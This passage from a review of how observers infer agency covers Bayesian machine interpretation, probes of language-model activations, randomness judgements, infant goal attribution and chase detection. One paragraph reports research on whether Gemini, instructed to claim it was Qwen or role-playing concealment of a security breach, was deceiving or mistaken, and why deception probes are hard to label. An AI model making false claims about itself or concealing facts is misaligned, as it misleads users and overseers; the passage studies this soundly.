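Suppose the observer's model is that somebody puts the cheese on a random side at every step, and that the smell is right 80 per cent of the time. The observer reads L as "the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8" and R as "the cheese is on the left with probability 0.2". The move from L to R follows a smell from the right. The probability that the cheese is next on the left but smells as if it is on the right is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability of a right smell is 0.5. The new belief should therefore be 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which matches R. The other three moves can be checked the same way.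 If cheese is worth 1, stepping left in L is also the optimal action, because it earns 0.8 on average and stepping right earns 0.2.

The rule does exclude some readings. Suppose the observer still assumes that the nose is right 80 per cent of the time, but also assumes that the cheese never moves. A second left smell should then raise the belief from 0.8 to 0.64/0.68 = 0.94, but the mouse stays in state L, which stands for 0.8. A machine needs more states to reason about a fixed cheese with an unreliable nose. Virgo and colleagues give an example whose state is the number of inputs of one kind minus the number of the other. If each input is right 75 per cent of the time, each extra input of one kind multiplies the odds by 3, so a lead of two always means odds of 9 to 1.

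Many readings of the two-state mouse still pass:

| Reading | Where the cheese goes | How often the smell is right | Belief in state L that the cheese is on the left | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good nose | Random side at each step | 80% | 80% | Reach the cheese |
| Poor nose | Random side at each step | 60% | 60% | Reach the cheese |
| Misleading nose | Random side at each step | 20% | 20% | Avoid the cheese |
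| Perfect nose | Never moves | 100% | 100% | Reach the cheese |
| Useless nose | Random side at each step | 50% | 50% | None, as all outcomes are equal |

The perfect-nose reading passes only because Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe after an impossible event. In state L, the mouse is supposedly certain that the cheese is on the left and will stay there, so a smell from the right should be impossible. If the mouse smells one anyway, it may change its mind completely. Virgo and colleagues allow this, although they mention stricter rules that might not.

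The misleading-nose reading reverses both the belief and the goal, just as the two explanations of Alice's call at poker differ in both. The mouse's internal workings give no reason to prefer one row of the table over another. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but leave open the possibility that the choice might be settled by wider facts, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for.

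### Consistency is not prediction

A Bayes factor compares an agent model with a rival, but Biehl and Virgo ask only whether a machine can be interpreted as an agent, given complete knowledge of its dynamics. The two-state mouse easily passes their test. But the rule "step towards the last smell" is at least as short as any description of the mouse's beliefs and goal, so by description length the mouse is another borderline case, like the thermostat.

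The criterion is also much stricter than a score such as a Bayes factor, which would hardly change if the mouse's mechanism put it in the wrong state once in a million steps. With that error, a left smell can lead to L or R, so under the criterion both states must stand for the same belief, and only interpretations like the useless nose remain. Virgo and colleagues prove this for every finite machine in which any input can lead from any state to any other. Real devices are noisy and real animals reason approximately, so the exact test will seldom apply to them, and Biehl and Virgo say that it does not cover approximate reasoning.

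On the other hand, the criterion works well even when beliefs are false, because it doesn't refer to the real environment. On the balloon grid, an object heading for where a balloon used to be would look clumsy, but it could still meet this criterion if its beliefs were consistent and its moves suited them.

The criterion doesn't exclude Block's table. A table with a separate state for every possible history can pass under any model of the world, because the observer can assign to each state whatever a Bayesian would believe after that history. The beliefs then update correctly by construction. If the stored answers are also the best ones for some goal, the table passes the whole test. The criterion constrains which states follow which, but not how the machine gets from one to the next.

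### Systems that change their own rules

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer has to consider the mechanism behind a system's behaviour, because inferring agency from behaviour alone makes behaviour the definition of agency, which is circular. Behaviour can also mislead. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and a brain is no less capable of agency when its body can't carry out its intentions. Two systems can earn similar rewards even if one maximises reward and the other tries to keep many possible paths open.

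They sort systems into three classes by how an input I becomes an output R:

- In Class I, the output is the current input multiplied by some factor, plus noise. The system has no memory.
- In Class II, R = T[I] plus noise, where T is a fixed transformation that may depend on past inputs.
- In Class III, the transformation itself changes in response to the system's own output, so that T at the next step is G(T, R) for some rule G.

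Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. They simulate one system of each class. The first is a thermostatic switch. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has already received. The third is a memristor that also slowly adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline.

When output is plotted against a smooth input wave, the switch gives two straight lines, the plain memristor gives a loop that repeats exactly, and the adaptive memristor gives a loop that drifts. In another test, the wave speeds up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, and a straight line is fitted to each four-second stretch. The plain memristor's sensitivity settles at a constant value, while the adaptive memristor's rises.

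These measurements use only inputs and outputs, so they are behavioural tests, which weakens the case against such tests. The other arguments are also weaker than they look. Bad cards can mislead you if you judge a player by one result, but much less if you score each decision given the cards the player held. Kagan and colleagues note that the system that keeps its paths open varies its behaviour far more than the reward-maximiser does, so an observer who looked beyond the total reward could tell them apart.

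The line between Class II and Class III also depends on the description. Since G never changes, an observer can count T as part of the system's memory, and the adaptive memristor then follows a fixed rule like the plain one. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a system. But their own classes seem to depend on one. They list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though both terms describe a controller that switches fully on or off.

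Used as a filter, the hierarchy would exclude AlphaGo's frozen policy network, as the test of adaptation did, but it would let through the adaptive memristor, whose only apparent goal is to keep two averages near set values.

### Looking for goals in a trained network

A large neural network has too many states to list and check one by one, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output).

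Xu and Rivera made an early attempt at this with a probe that classified versions of LLaMA-2-7B by their activations. It identified the versions trained on every token with over 70 per cent accuracy. They also tested it on a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives one signal per text. The probe classed this model as sparsely trained about 66 per cent of the time, a result they call tentative. Training evidently leaves traces in the activations, but Xu and Rivera say the probe may be responding to their fine-tuning process in general.

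Another of Xu and Rivera's experiments gives a reason for caution. In a simulated taxi game with 500 states, they trained classifiers to tell whether a policy had been learned from rewards in a few states or in all of them. These classifiers took the policies themselves as input, not activations. As a check, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the actions in competent policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays where it is.

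### A language model's map and plan

The grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues are more informative because the researchers know the true map and can calculate the best moves. They recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before it began to reason about a move and just after it finished. For each square, a probe used the activations and the square's coordinates to predict whether it contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing.

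A small neural network used as a probe got about 70 per cent of squares right, and 76 per cent on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe got only 39 per cent right on 11 × 11 grids, so the map isn't stored in a simple form. The decoded maps were blurry. They usually marked the right squares for the model and the goal, but also marked several neighbours, and they often left out walls. Even on 15 × 15 grids, though, the probe's best guess for either position was less than two steps off on average.

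Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's moves made sense on the map decoded from it. Of its wrong moves, 58 per cent would have been right on that map. The figure fell from 88 per cent on grids with few walls to 37 per cent in the densest mazes. The lower figure is not clearly better than chance, since a random choice among four directions would be right at least a quarter of the time.

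The decoded map also makes some of the model's good moves look wrong:

| Grid size | Moves that are optimal on the true map | Moves that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

On the largest grids, switching from the true map to the decoded one makes about as many right moves wrong as wrong moves right. On smaller grids, it makes more right moves wrong than the reverse. So an observer predicting the next move would do at least as well with the true map. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurry map to one best guess. When they instead allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true map did. But a longer list of candidates also makes more moves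 count as optimal, so without a penalty for its length, some of that improvement is automatic.

They also looked for plans with another probe, which predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66 per cent of the time from activations recorded after the reasoning, and 42 per cent from activations recorded before. For the first five moves together, the probe did better with the earlier activations, getting all five right 7.3 per cent of the time. Uniform guessing would get 0.1 per cent, but that is a low baseline because routes to a goal contain many straight runs. A probe that picked up only the rough direction of the goal could repeat one move five times and often be right. There is therefore little evidence that the model stores a plan beyond the next move or two.

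The probe's accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model reasoned. Arghal and colleagues think the model may be replacing general information about the grid with information about its next move.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on grids where they had moved its position or the goal, and copied activations from one run into another. Replacing a single layer's activations at the token positions where their probes worked did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the answer. It is still unclear whether the decoded map guides the model's moves.

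The internal evidence changed the explanation of some of the model's mistakes from carelessness to misperception, but it didn't overturn the verdict from behaviour that the model was heading for the goal far more reliably than chance. The explanation changed in the same way for the mouse whose nose was right 80 per cent of the time, once the causal model included what the mouse smelled. But a device that followed a fixed rule on a blurry map would make the same kind of mistakes, and the study didn't compare the model with such a device. The study found the model's attraction to useless keys by changing the grid, not by using the probes.

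### Pinning down beliefs and goals together

On the grid, the researchers knew what goal the model was supposed to have. This matters because, as Smith and colleagues explain, if you know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, you can often work out the third. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are a reasonable first guess at an animal's desires, so you can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain.

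A model that says something false may know the truth and want to mislead, or it may be honestly mistaken. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this apparent lie, and concluded that the instruction had probably changed what it believed. In another test, Gemini played a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the President. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini, so it had probably been writing fiction and not trying to deceive anyone.

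This is the same problem as with the two-state mouse, which takes the same steps whether it likes cheese and has a good nose or dislikes cheese and has a misleading one. A probe doesn't avoid the problem, because training one to detect deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and those labels depend on the beliefs and goals the probe is supposed to reveal. Using invented documents to train a belief into the model doesn't avoid it either, because researchers still have to check whether the model holds that belief. Smith and colleagues think it may help to study models that take actions as well as talk, because a model's actions can then contradict what it has said.

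They also warn against reading too much into a probe that finds nothing. A chess program may often win pieces by discovered attack, moving one piece out of the way so that another can strike. An opponent can learn to expect this, but the program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks because it finds each one through a new search of possible moves.

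## Inferring an unseen agent from patterns and traces

In *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023), a hiker on a fading forest trail finds a small stack of rocks and concludes that somebody has been there. The stack is the only evidence. The hiker never saw the builder move, so can't model its policy, and can't experiment on the builder or examine its internal workings. An observer can still compute a Bayes factor by dividing the probability that a person would leave this stack by the probability that rocks would fall this way, but those two probabilities are hard to estimate.

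### Randomness as a comparison of models

The simplest natural process to model is pure chance. In *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues imagine a driver who pulls up behind eight black cars and suspects a reason for it, such as a visiting dignitary. Eight cars of assorted colours wouldn't raise that suspicion. Similarly, a fair coin is as likely to produce eight heads in a row as any other specific sequence of eight flips (1 in 256), but eight heads make people suspect the coin.

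This looks like a mistake about probability. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, treat it instead as model selection, in which people ask whether a random or a regular process produced what they see. The randomness of a sequence X is then a log-likelihood ratio:

random(X) = log [ P(X | random) / P(X | regular) ].

Every sequence of eight As and Bs has P(X | random) = 1/256, so comparisons between sequences depend only on the model of a regular process. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *Probability, algorithmic complexity, and subjective randomness*, use a model that strings together a few simple patterns. In a version with round numbers, the process starts with a run of As or a run of Bs, with probability 1/3 each, or with ABAB… or BABA…, with probability 1/6 each. Before each later symbol, it continues the current pattern with probability 0.8.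 Otherwise it picks again from all four with the same starting probabilities, so a new run of As has probability 0.2 × 1/3 = 1/15 and a new ABAB… has probability 0.2 × 1/6 = 1/30.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum score a sequence by the most likely way of producing it. For AAAAAAAA, that is a run of As continued seven times, which has probability 1/3 × 0.8⁷ = 0.070. A fair coin would produce the same sequence with probability 0.0039, so random(X) is ln(0.0039/0.070) = −2.9 nats, or odds of 18 to 1 in favor of a regular process.

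AABABBAB has no such simple description. The most likely way to produce it is a run of two As, then BAB, then BAB again. This takes two fresh starts and five continuations, and its probability is 1/3 × (1/30)² × 0.8⁵ = 0.00012. random(X) is therefore +3.5 nats, or odds of 32 to 1 in favor of the coin. A marginal likelihood requires adding up every way of producing each sequence. That would change the odds to 35 to 1 for the earlier sequence and 7 to 1 for this one, but each would still favor the same explanation.

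The four patterns are too few to match human judgement. When 20 students classified eight-symbol sequences as coin flips or not, the four-pattern model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.65. For a model with 22 patterns, which also allowed for symmetry and for repeating the first half, the correlation was 0.83. Counting every computer program as a possible regular process, at the opposite extreme, would include patterns that people don't see. The randomness of a sequence would then equal the length of its shortest program minus the length of the sequence, which is the usual definition in algorithmic information theory. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a short program can generate the binary digits of π, but hardly anyone would see a pattern in them.

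### Astronaut or nature

People may treat regular processes and agents as nearly the same, although a regular process need not be an agent. Meng, Griffiths and Xu (2017) tested whether they do in *Inferring Intentional Agents From Violation of Randomness*, using all 256 binary sequences of length eight. Forty participants imagined being space rescuers who pick up bursts of eight radio waves, each wave being one of two types. They were told that the two types were equally likely in nature, and they decided whether each burst came from a lost astronaut or a natural phenomenon. Another 34 people saw the same sequences without the story and decided whether each came from a random process, such as a fair coin, or a nonrandom one.

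A sequence's agency score is the share of the first group who chose the astronaut, and its nonrandomness score is the share of the second group who chose a nonrandom process. The two scores correlated at 0.84. This is about as high as could reasonably be expected, because the agency group's scores for the original and swapped sequences also correlated at only 0.84, even though swapping the two types of wave should not change the answer.

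The 22-pattern model, without the extra symmetry rules, fitted both groups about equally well. Its predictions correlated at 0.72 with the agency judgements and 0.75 with the randomness judgements. The best-fitting probability of continuing a pattern was almost the same too, at 0.44 and 0.45. Here are the scores for four of the sequences, along with the odds from the four-pattern model above:

| Sequence | Odds under the four-pattern model | Nonrandomness score | Agency score |
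|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 18 to 1 regular | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| AAAABBBB | 1.5 to 1 regular | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| ABABABAB | 9 to 1 regular | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| AABABBAB | 32 to 1 random | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Most people called strict alternation nonrandom, but its agency score was slightly below the average of 0.43 for all sequences. This is a mild exception to the overall trend, in which a nonrandomness score of 0.60 corresponds to an agency score of about 0.48, because sequences typically differ from the trend by about 0.08.

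Meng and colleagues also asked people to produce sequences. 105 participants imagined being the lost astronaut and chose one burst to send, while 107 others wrote the least random-looking sequence they could. Both groups did fairly well. The astronauts' bursts averaged an agency score of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for all sequences, and the other group's sequences averaged a nonrandomness score of 0.62, compared with 0.50. Of the 105 astronauts, 87 sent a sequence that someone in the other group also wrote.

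The most popular distress signal was AAAAAAAA, which 40 astronauts sent, followed by ABABABAB, which 20 sent. So roughly a fifth of the astronauts chose a signal that 60 per cent of the rescuers would have ignored.

Meng and colleagues say that a more precise account needs a direct estimate of the probability that an agent would produce each sequence, from a much larger sample. But their own sample is large enough for a rough estimate for the most common signals. An astronaut sends strict alternation, starting with either wave, with probability 20/105, or 0.19. A coin produces it with probability 2/256. The signal is therefore about 24 times as likely to come from an astronaut as from a coin, so a rescuer who started at even odds should have changed course.

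### Why regularity is not enough

Strict alternation may not indicate an agent, because some natural things alternate too. The psychologists Feldman and Tremoulet suggested in 2008 that a signal looks intelligent when it is "patterned, but neither perfectly periodic nor completely chaotic". A periodic burst might come from a pulsar, a spinning star whose beam sweeps past the Earth at regular intervals, and a patternless signal might be interference. If Feldman and Tremoulet are right, the agency score should be highest for sequences of moderate complexity.

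Meng and colleagues found no such peak. The agency score kept rising with nonrandomness, and the simplest sequence, AAAAAAAA, scored 0.76. But their story gave participants little reason to consider a regular natural source such as a pulsar. They told participants that natural waves of both types were equally likely. Most people would take this to mean that the natural source behaves like a fair coin, in which case any regularity is evidence for the astronaut. Taken literally, the instruction also allows a natural source that alternates between the two waves, since it produces both equally often, but not one that always produces the same wave. This may be why alternation lost more support than the constant signal did, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

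The odds change if the observer also considers a natural oscillator that always alternates and is equally likely to start with either wave. The oscillator produces strict alternation with probability 1, compared with 0.19 for an astronaut and 0.008 for a coin. With equal priors, the odds are about 5 to 1 for the oscillator over the astronaut, even though the signal is the same and just as compressible as before.

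A test based only on compressibility can't make this distinction. *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness* (Biehl and Polani, 2015) defines the apparent goal-directedness of a recording as the number of bits that a compression program such as gzip saves on it, because any directedness must leave some pattern, and any pattern makes the recording more compressible. But a compressible recording need not come from anything goal-directed. If a pulsar emits one pulse every ten time steps, a recording of 10,000 steps has 10,000 bits, and replacing it with the rule "a pulse at every tenth step" saves nearly all of them. A human message of the same length would usually score lower, because it keeps introducing new material.

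This measure is too generous. Biehl and Polani note that a ball flying through the air also scores high, so they require a second sign, which they call apparent action. The observer must make the same observation twice, with the same memory contents, and a different observation must follow each time. They measure this by the conditional entropy H(S′ | S, M), the uncertainty that remains about the next observation S′ given the present observation S and memory M.

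Whether the pulsar passes depends on how much the observer remembers. For an observer who remembers nothing, silence may be followed by more silence or by a pulse, so the average uncertainty is 0.45 bits per step. An observer who remembers the last nine steps always knows what comes next, so the uncertainty is zero and the pulsar fails.

Requiring both unpredictability and a pattern comes close to Feldman and Tremoulet's middle ground. It rules out a particle jostled by molecules, which is unpredictable but has little pattern. It also rules out the ball, whose patterned motion is predictable to anyone who remembers where it was a moment ago. A thief who tries one safe combination after another meets both requirements, because nobody can predict the next attempt and the thief never repeats one.

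A coin that lands heads nine times in ten also produces a signal of middling complexity. Each toss has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so an ideal compressor saves 0.53 of the one bit needed to record it. Middling complexity therefore rules out the fair coin and the clock, but not other devices. To do better, the observer has to specify what natural processes could have produced in the particular case.

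### Order and its causes in infancy

By 12 months, infants connect order with agents. In a 2010 study by Newman, Keil and colleagues, 12-month-olds saw a ball turn a messy pile of red and blue blocks into two neat columns sorted by colour, or do the reverse. The ball had eyes for some infants but not for others. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. They looked longer when the ball without eyes created order than when it created disorder, but when the ball had eyes, it made no difference which it created. A second experiment found a similar pattern with a mechanical claw and a human hand. Seven-month-olds showed no consistent difference.

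In Ma and Xu (2013), infants of nine or ten months associated a regular sequence of coloured balls, such as yellow, yellow, red, repeated three times, with a human hand and not with a mechanical one. A process that picked either colour at random would produce that exact sequence once in 512 tries. Meng and colleagues object that researchers in earlier studies like this one never measured how regular their sequences were. They picked a few that looked regular to them, so some irregular sequences may also look like an agent's work, and some regular ones may not.

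The results also don't show whether the infants were comparing possible causes or had simply learned, from watching people put away toys and fold laundry, that hands and tidy results go together. Infants who compare causes should treat order as weaker evidence of an agent when a natural process could explain it, whereas infants who rely on the association should infer an agent either way.

The evidence supports the second prediction better. A ball rolling down a xylophone makes an orderly series of notes, but Meng and colleagues cite evidence that neither adults nor infants see the ball as an agent. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that when a natural force such as gravity can produce the order, people's tendency to infer an agent can disappear or reverse. In a model comparison, the natural force makes the order more probable without an agent, which lowers the Bayes factor in favor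 of an agent. These results don't rule out association, and Jara-Ettinger and Schachner think people use both.

### Simulating what nature would do

An observer needs a model of physics to predict what gravity can do. In a study first published in 2021, Lopez-Brau and colleagues tested whether people use such a model. Participants saw pictures of a cardboard box with one, two or three blocks inside. The blocks could have fallen through a funnel in the top, or a person could have reached in through an opening in the side and moved them. For each of 34 arrangements, 160 participants rated how likely it was that a person had moved some or all of the blocks. They saw either a tall box or a short one, and a video beforehand led them to think the blocks were heavy or light.

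The model has no description of a person at all. It estimates only how well physics explains the scene, in three steps:

1. A physics engine, the kind of software that moves objects in video games, simulates dropping the blocks through the funnel 10,000 times.
2. After each drop, the model pairs the simulated blocks with those in the picture in whichever way fits best. It gives each pair a score between 0 and 1 for closeness and averages the scores. It tolerates sideways differences but almost no difference in height, so a stacked block can't pass for one lying nearby.
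3. The average over all 10,000 drops stands for the probability that the scene arose naturally. The lower it is, the more the model suspects a person.

Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.86. People also took the physics into account. They rated a stack directly under the funnel as more natural if the blocks were heavy, presumably because light ones would bounce off each other. They rated three blocks lying far from the funnel as more natural if the blocks were light and the box was tall.

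These adjustments were small, which Lopez-Brau thinks may be because each participant saw only one height and one weight. But they are better evidence for mental physics than the overall correlation. A cruder rule, such as "suspect a person if the blocks are stacked or far from the funnel", might also have predicted much of the variation between pictures, but it wouldn't predict more suspicion for the same picture when the blocks are lighter.

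Averaging the blocks' scores is a questionable choice. Suppose two blocks always land where the picture shows them, and the third is somewhere no falling block could reach. The scores average two-thirds, although a person must have moved the third block. Multiplying the scores would give zero, which suits the task because participants judged whether a person had moved "some or all" of the blocks.

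A larger limitation is that the model leaves out the person, so it covers only one of the two explanations being compared. A scene that is improbable under physics is no evidence for a person if a person would be just as unlikely to leave it. Lopez-Brau accepts that people may consider both explanations at once. If they do, a model that also accounted for what a person would be likely and able to do should predict their ratings better.

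### What a person would leave behind

People often leave small mistakes in what they make. Lopez-Brau compares two sheets of black paper with rows of round holes. If the holes are perfect, the maker probably used a stencil or a machine, while slightly uneven holes look like somebody cut them with scissors. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner cite a study in which people were more likely to think that overly perfect objects came from a factory. An agent model accounts for such mistakes with its rationality parameter. A person with scissors slips only now and then, so the model gives a low probability to both a flawless sheet and a sheet of ragged tears.

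Lopez-Brau suspects that human vision is tuned to such slips. In one experiment, 100 participants searched for a slightly crooked tower of blocks among straight ones, or for a straight tower among crooked ones. They found the crooked tower more accurately, and about 0.07 seconds faster. The advantage in accuracy fell by more than half when the blocks were separated and so didn't look like towers. But this is weak evidence about agents, because nobody had to judge whether a person had built anything. A crooked tower may be easier to find because the straight ones around it all look alike. Separating the blocks also made both searches much harder, which may be why the advantage shrank.

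A fuller model of the person includes what the person was trying to do. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people maps of a room with up to three doors, three possible goals in the corners and a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. Participants judged which door the visitor had used and which goal the visitor was heading for. The model of this inference adds up every path t that could connect the two:

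P(crumbs | door, goal) = Σ P(crumbs | t) × P(t | door, goal).

Here P(t | door, goal) comes from an agent model that strongly favours efficient paths. The visitor is equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point along the path t, so P(crumbs | t) is 1 divided by the length of the path if the path crosses the crumbs, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the room has one door. Goal A has one shortest path, which is five squares long and crosses the crumbs, giving a probability of 1/5. Goal B also has one shortest path, which is ten squares long and crosses the crumbs, giving 1/10. Goal C has four shortest paths of eight squares each, and only one crosses the crumbs, giving 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. If the three goals were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now about 60, 30 and 9 per cent.

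The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.94 across 23 such rooms. They matched even where the crumbs left several possibilities open. In a second experiment, participants drew the path they thought the visitor had taken, and their drawings closely matched the paths to which the model assigned high probability.

Participants in these two experiments were told that somebody had been in the room, so the experiments tested how people infer a goal, not how they detect an agent. A third experiment came closer to testing detection. Participants saw two pieces of evidence and judged whether one visitor or two had left them, which they found harder but could still do. A second visitor can explain crumbs that no single efficient path would cross, but the model penalizes that explanation for its extra door and goal.

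To detect the first visitor in the same way, an observer would need the Bayes factor for one visitor over none. Neither study included this calculation, which would combine the model of a visitor from the crumb experiments with the model of physics from the box experiment.

A hypothesis about an unseen maker can also predict things that nobody has checked yet. In 2008, archaeologists found a vulture's wing bone in a German cave, with a V-shaped notch at one end and a series of evenly rounded holes. The bone was about 40,000 years old, so they couldn't watch its maker or change the maker's circumstances, but they could test what the object did. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner recount that blowing into an accurate replica while covering different holes produced recognisable musical notes. A bone made as a flute should produce such notes, whereas accidental damage would give no reason to expect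 them.

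## How people detect agents from movement and interaction

When people watch something move, they often decide within seconds whether it has a goal. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving. Most viewers described a story in which the large triangle chases the small triangle and the circle, which try to get away. The shapes had no faces or limbs, so viewers had only the movement to judge by.

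Judgements like these can serve as a benchmark for the formal criteria because they show which movements people find easier to explain with a goal. An experimenter can change a display one feature at a time to find out why. The judgements aren't the right answers, though, since the triangles had no goals of their own.

### What surprises infants

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews a series of experiments that began with a 1995 study by György Gergely, Csibra and colleagues. Infants repeatedly watched a ball jump over a barrier to reach another ball, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed two new versions, one in which the ball made the same jump and one in which it went straight to the second ball. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump. They had already seen that movement many times,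 so if only novelty mattered, they should have looked longer at the straight path.

Removing the barrier is the same kind of experiment as moving the mouse's cheese. While the barrier is there, the models "it jumps" and "it takes the shortest way to the other ball" predict the same movement. Once it is gone, the first model still predicts a jump but the second predicts a straight path, so a jump should surprise only an infant who was using the second model.

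In a control version, the barrier stood behind the ball, so the ball jumped with nothing in its way. Infants who had watched this showed no particular surprise at a later jump. Of these experiments, the control comes closest to testing agent detection, because the jump and its end point are the same as before but the goal no longer explains the jump.

If these infants had fully compared the models, they would still have expected another jump. Suppose the rule "it jumps" gives each pointless jump a probability of 0.9, and the goal of reaching the other ball efficiently gives it 0.1. After six jumps, the odds for the rule are 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, so the straight path should have surprised them. The infants seem to have given up the goal as an explanation without adopting the rule, although the lack of a difference in looking times is weak evidence for this.

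Csibra's explanation is that infants relate an action to its end state and to the constraints of the surroundings, and accept a goal only if the action is an efficient way to reach it. Someone who assumes efficiency and knows two of these things can work out the third. Twelve-month-olds could do this in both of the following cases:

- **Unknown goal.** A small ball goes through a narrow gap. A bigger ball follows it but takes a detour around the barriers, and both leave the screen before anything is caught. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour.
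- **Unknown constraint.** A ball jumps over a space that a screen hides from view. When the experimenters removed the screen, infants looked longer if there was nothing behind it. An empty space breaks no law of physics, but it makes the jump pointless.

An association between jumping and barriers might explain the second result, but not the first. The assumption that agents act efficiently explains both, so these studies suggest that infants make something like a rationality assumption by their first birthday.

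The psychologist David Premack had earlier proposed that infants treat anything that moves by itself as having goals. Csibra reports that 12-month-olds were more likely to attribute a goal to a ball that seemed to start moving by itself than to one that another object had launched. But infants of 9 and 12 months still attributed goals when the experimenters removed every sign of self-propulsion, as long as the movement was efficient. Csibra suggests that seeing a movement adjust to its circumstances may be enough to make infants look for a goal. This is close to the test in *Discovering Agents*, which checks for a policy that changes when its effects change.

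Infants can make these inferences without thinking about minds, because in these displays a goal and the real layout of the scene predict everything that a desire and a belief would. An agent model that plans with a correct map of the world is therefore enough. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used such a model to explain several of these inferences qualitatively.

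### Finding a chase in a crowd

The infants watched only one or two moving balls, but an observer watching a crowd first has to find the movement that needs explaining. Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl studied this problem in 2009 with discs moving around a screen. On some trials one disc, the "wolf", chased another, the "sheep", and participants had to say whether there was a chase. The experimenters varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from the direct line to the sheep. People easily spotted a wolf that headed almost straight for the sheep, but did much worse as the permitted deviation grew.

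One explanation is that a few simple cues in the motion trigger the impression of a chase without any reasoning about goals, and a wolf that strays too far no longer provides those cues. The alternative is that people weigh the evidence that the wolf has a goal, and straying weakens that evidence.

A calculation suggests that lack of evidence isn't the main problem. Suppose the wolf repeatedly picks a new random heading within the permitted range, while the other discs can pick any direction.

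| Maximum deviation to either side | How much likelier each heading is for a wolf than for a random disc | Evidence per heading |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 6 times | 1.79 nats |
| 60° | 3 times | 1.10 nats |
| 90° | 2 times | 0.69 nats |

Even at 90°, twenty headings provide 13.9 nats of evidence. Ten discs give 90 ways to pick a wolf and a sheep, so the observer should subtract ln 90 = 4.5 nats for the search, which still leaves odds of more than 11,000 to 1 in favour of a chase. On average, the wolf also approaches a stationary sheep at 64 per cent of its full speed. An ideal observer would find the wolf quickly, so people who miss it must be failing to collect or remember the evidence.

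In another of the 2009 tasks, participants steered the sheep themselves and tried not to get caught. Wolves with an intermediate deviation were the most dangerous, because direct ones were easy to notice and very erratic ones made too little progress. People can therefore miss a pursuer that is quite good at catching them.

*Linking perceptual animacy to attention* reports that people take longer to find a chase when there are more objects on the screen, so a chase doesn't stand out at once as it would if chasing were a basic visual cue like colour. Each extra object slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed a search for objects of the same colour. The study concludes that people have to search effortfully through subsets of the possible items. Other researchers have since modelled this search in terms of attention. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task* describes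 an experiment that tests one such model by again varying how directly the chaser heads for its target.

The two explanations may describe different stages of the same process. In *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, Gao, Baker and colleagues (2019) propose that people first search the whole scene quickly for features of goal-directed movement. A slower process then selects some of the objects and infers what they intend. On this account, the cues pick out candidate systems before any comparison of explanations begins, so a wolf that the first stage misses is never considered in the second, even if its movement would have given strong evidence of its intentions.

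### Running a planner in reverse

A leading account of the second stage is inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that people have a rough model of how an agent with a given goal would act, and use Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer divides the right-hand side by its sum over all goals. The first factor on the right comes from a planner that follows the same soft-optimal policy that MEG uses, with a rationality parameter β.

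In the main experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused at various points so they could rate how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and others had a wall with a gap. When the wall was solid, a dot that went around it could equally well be heading for A or B. When there was a gap, people who saw the dot go around the wall thought B much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have taken the shorter route through the gap.

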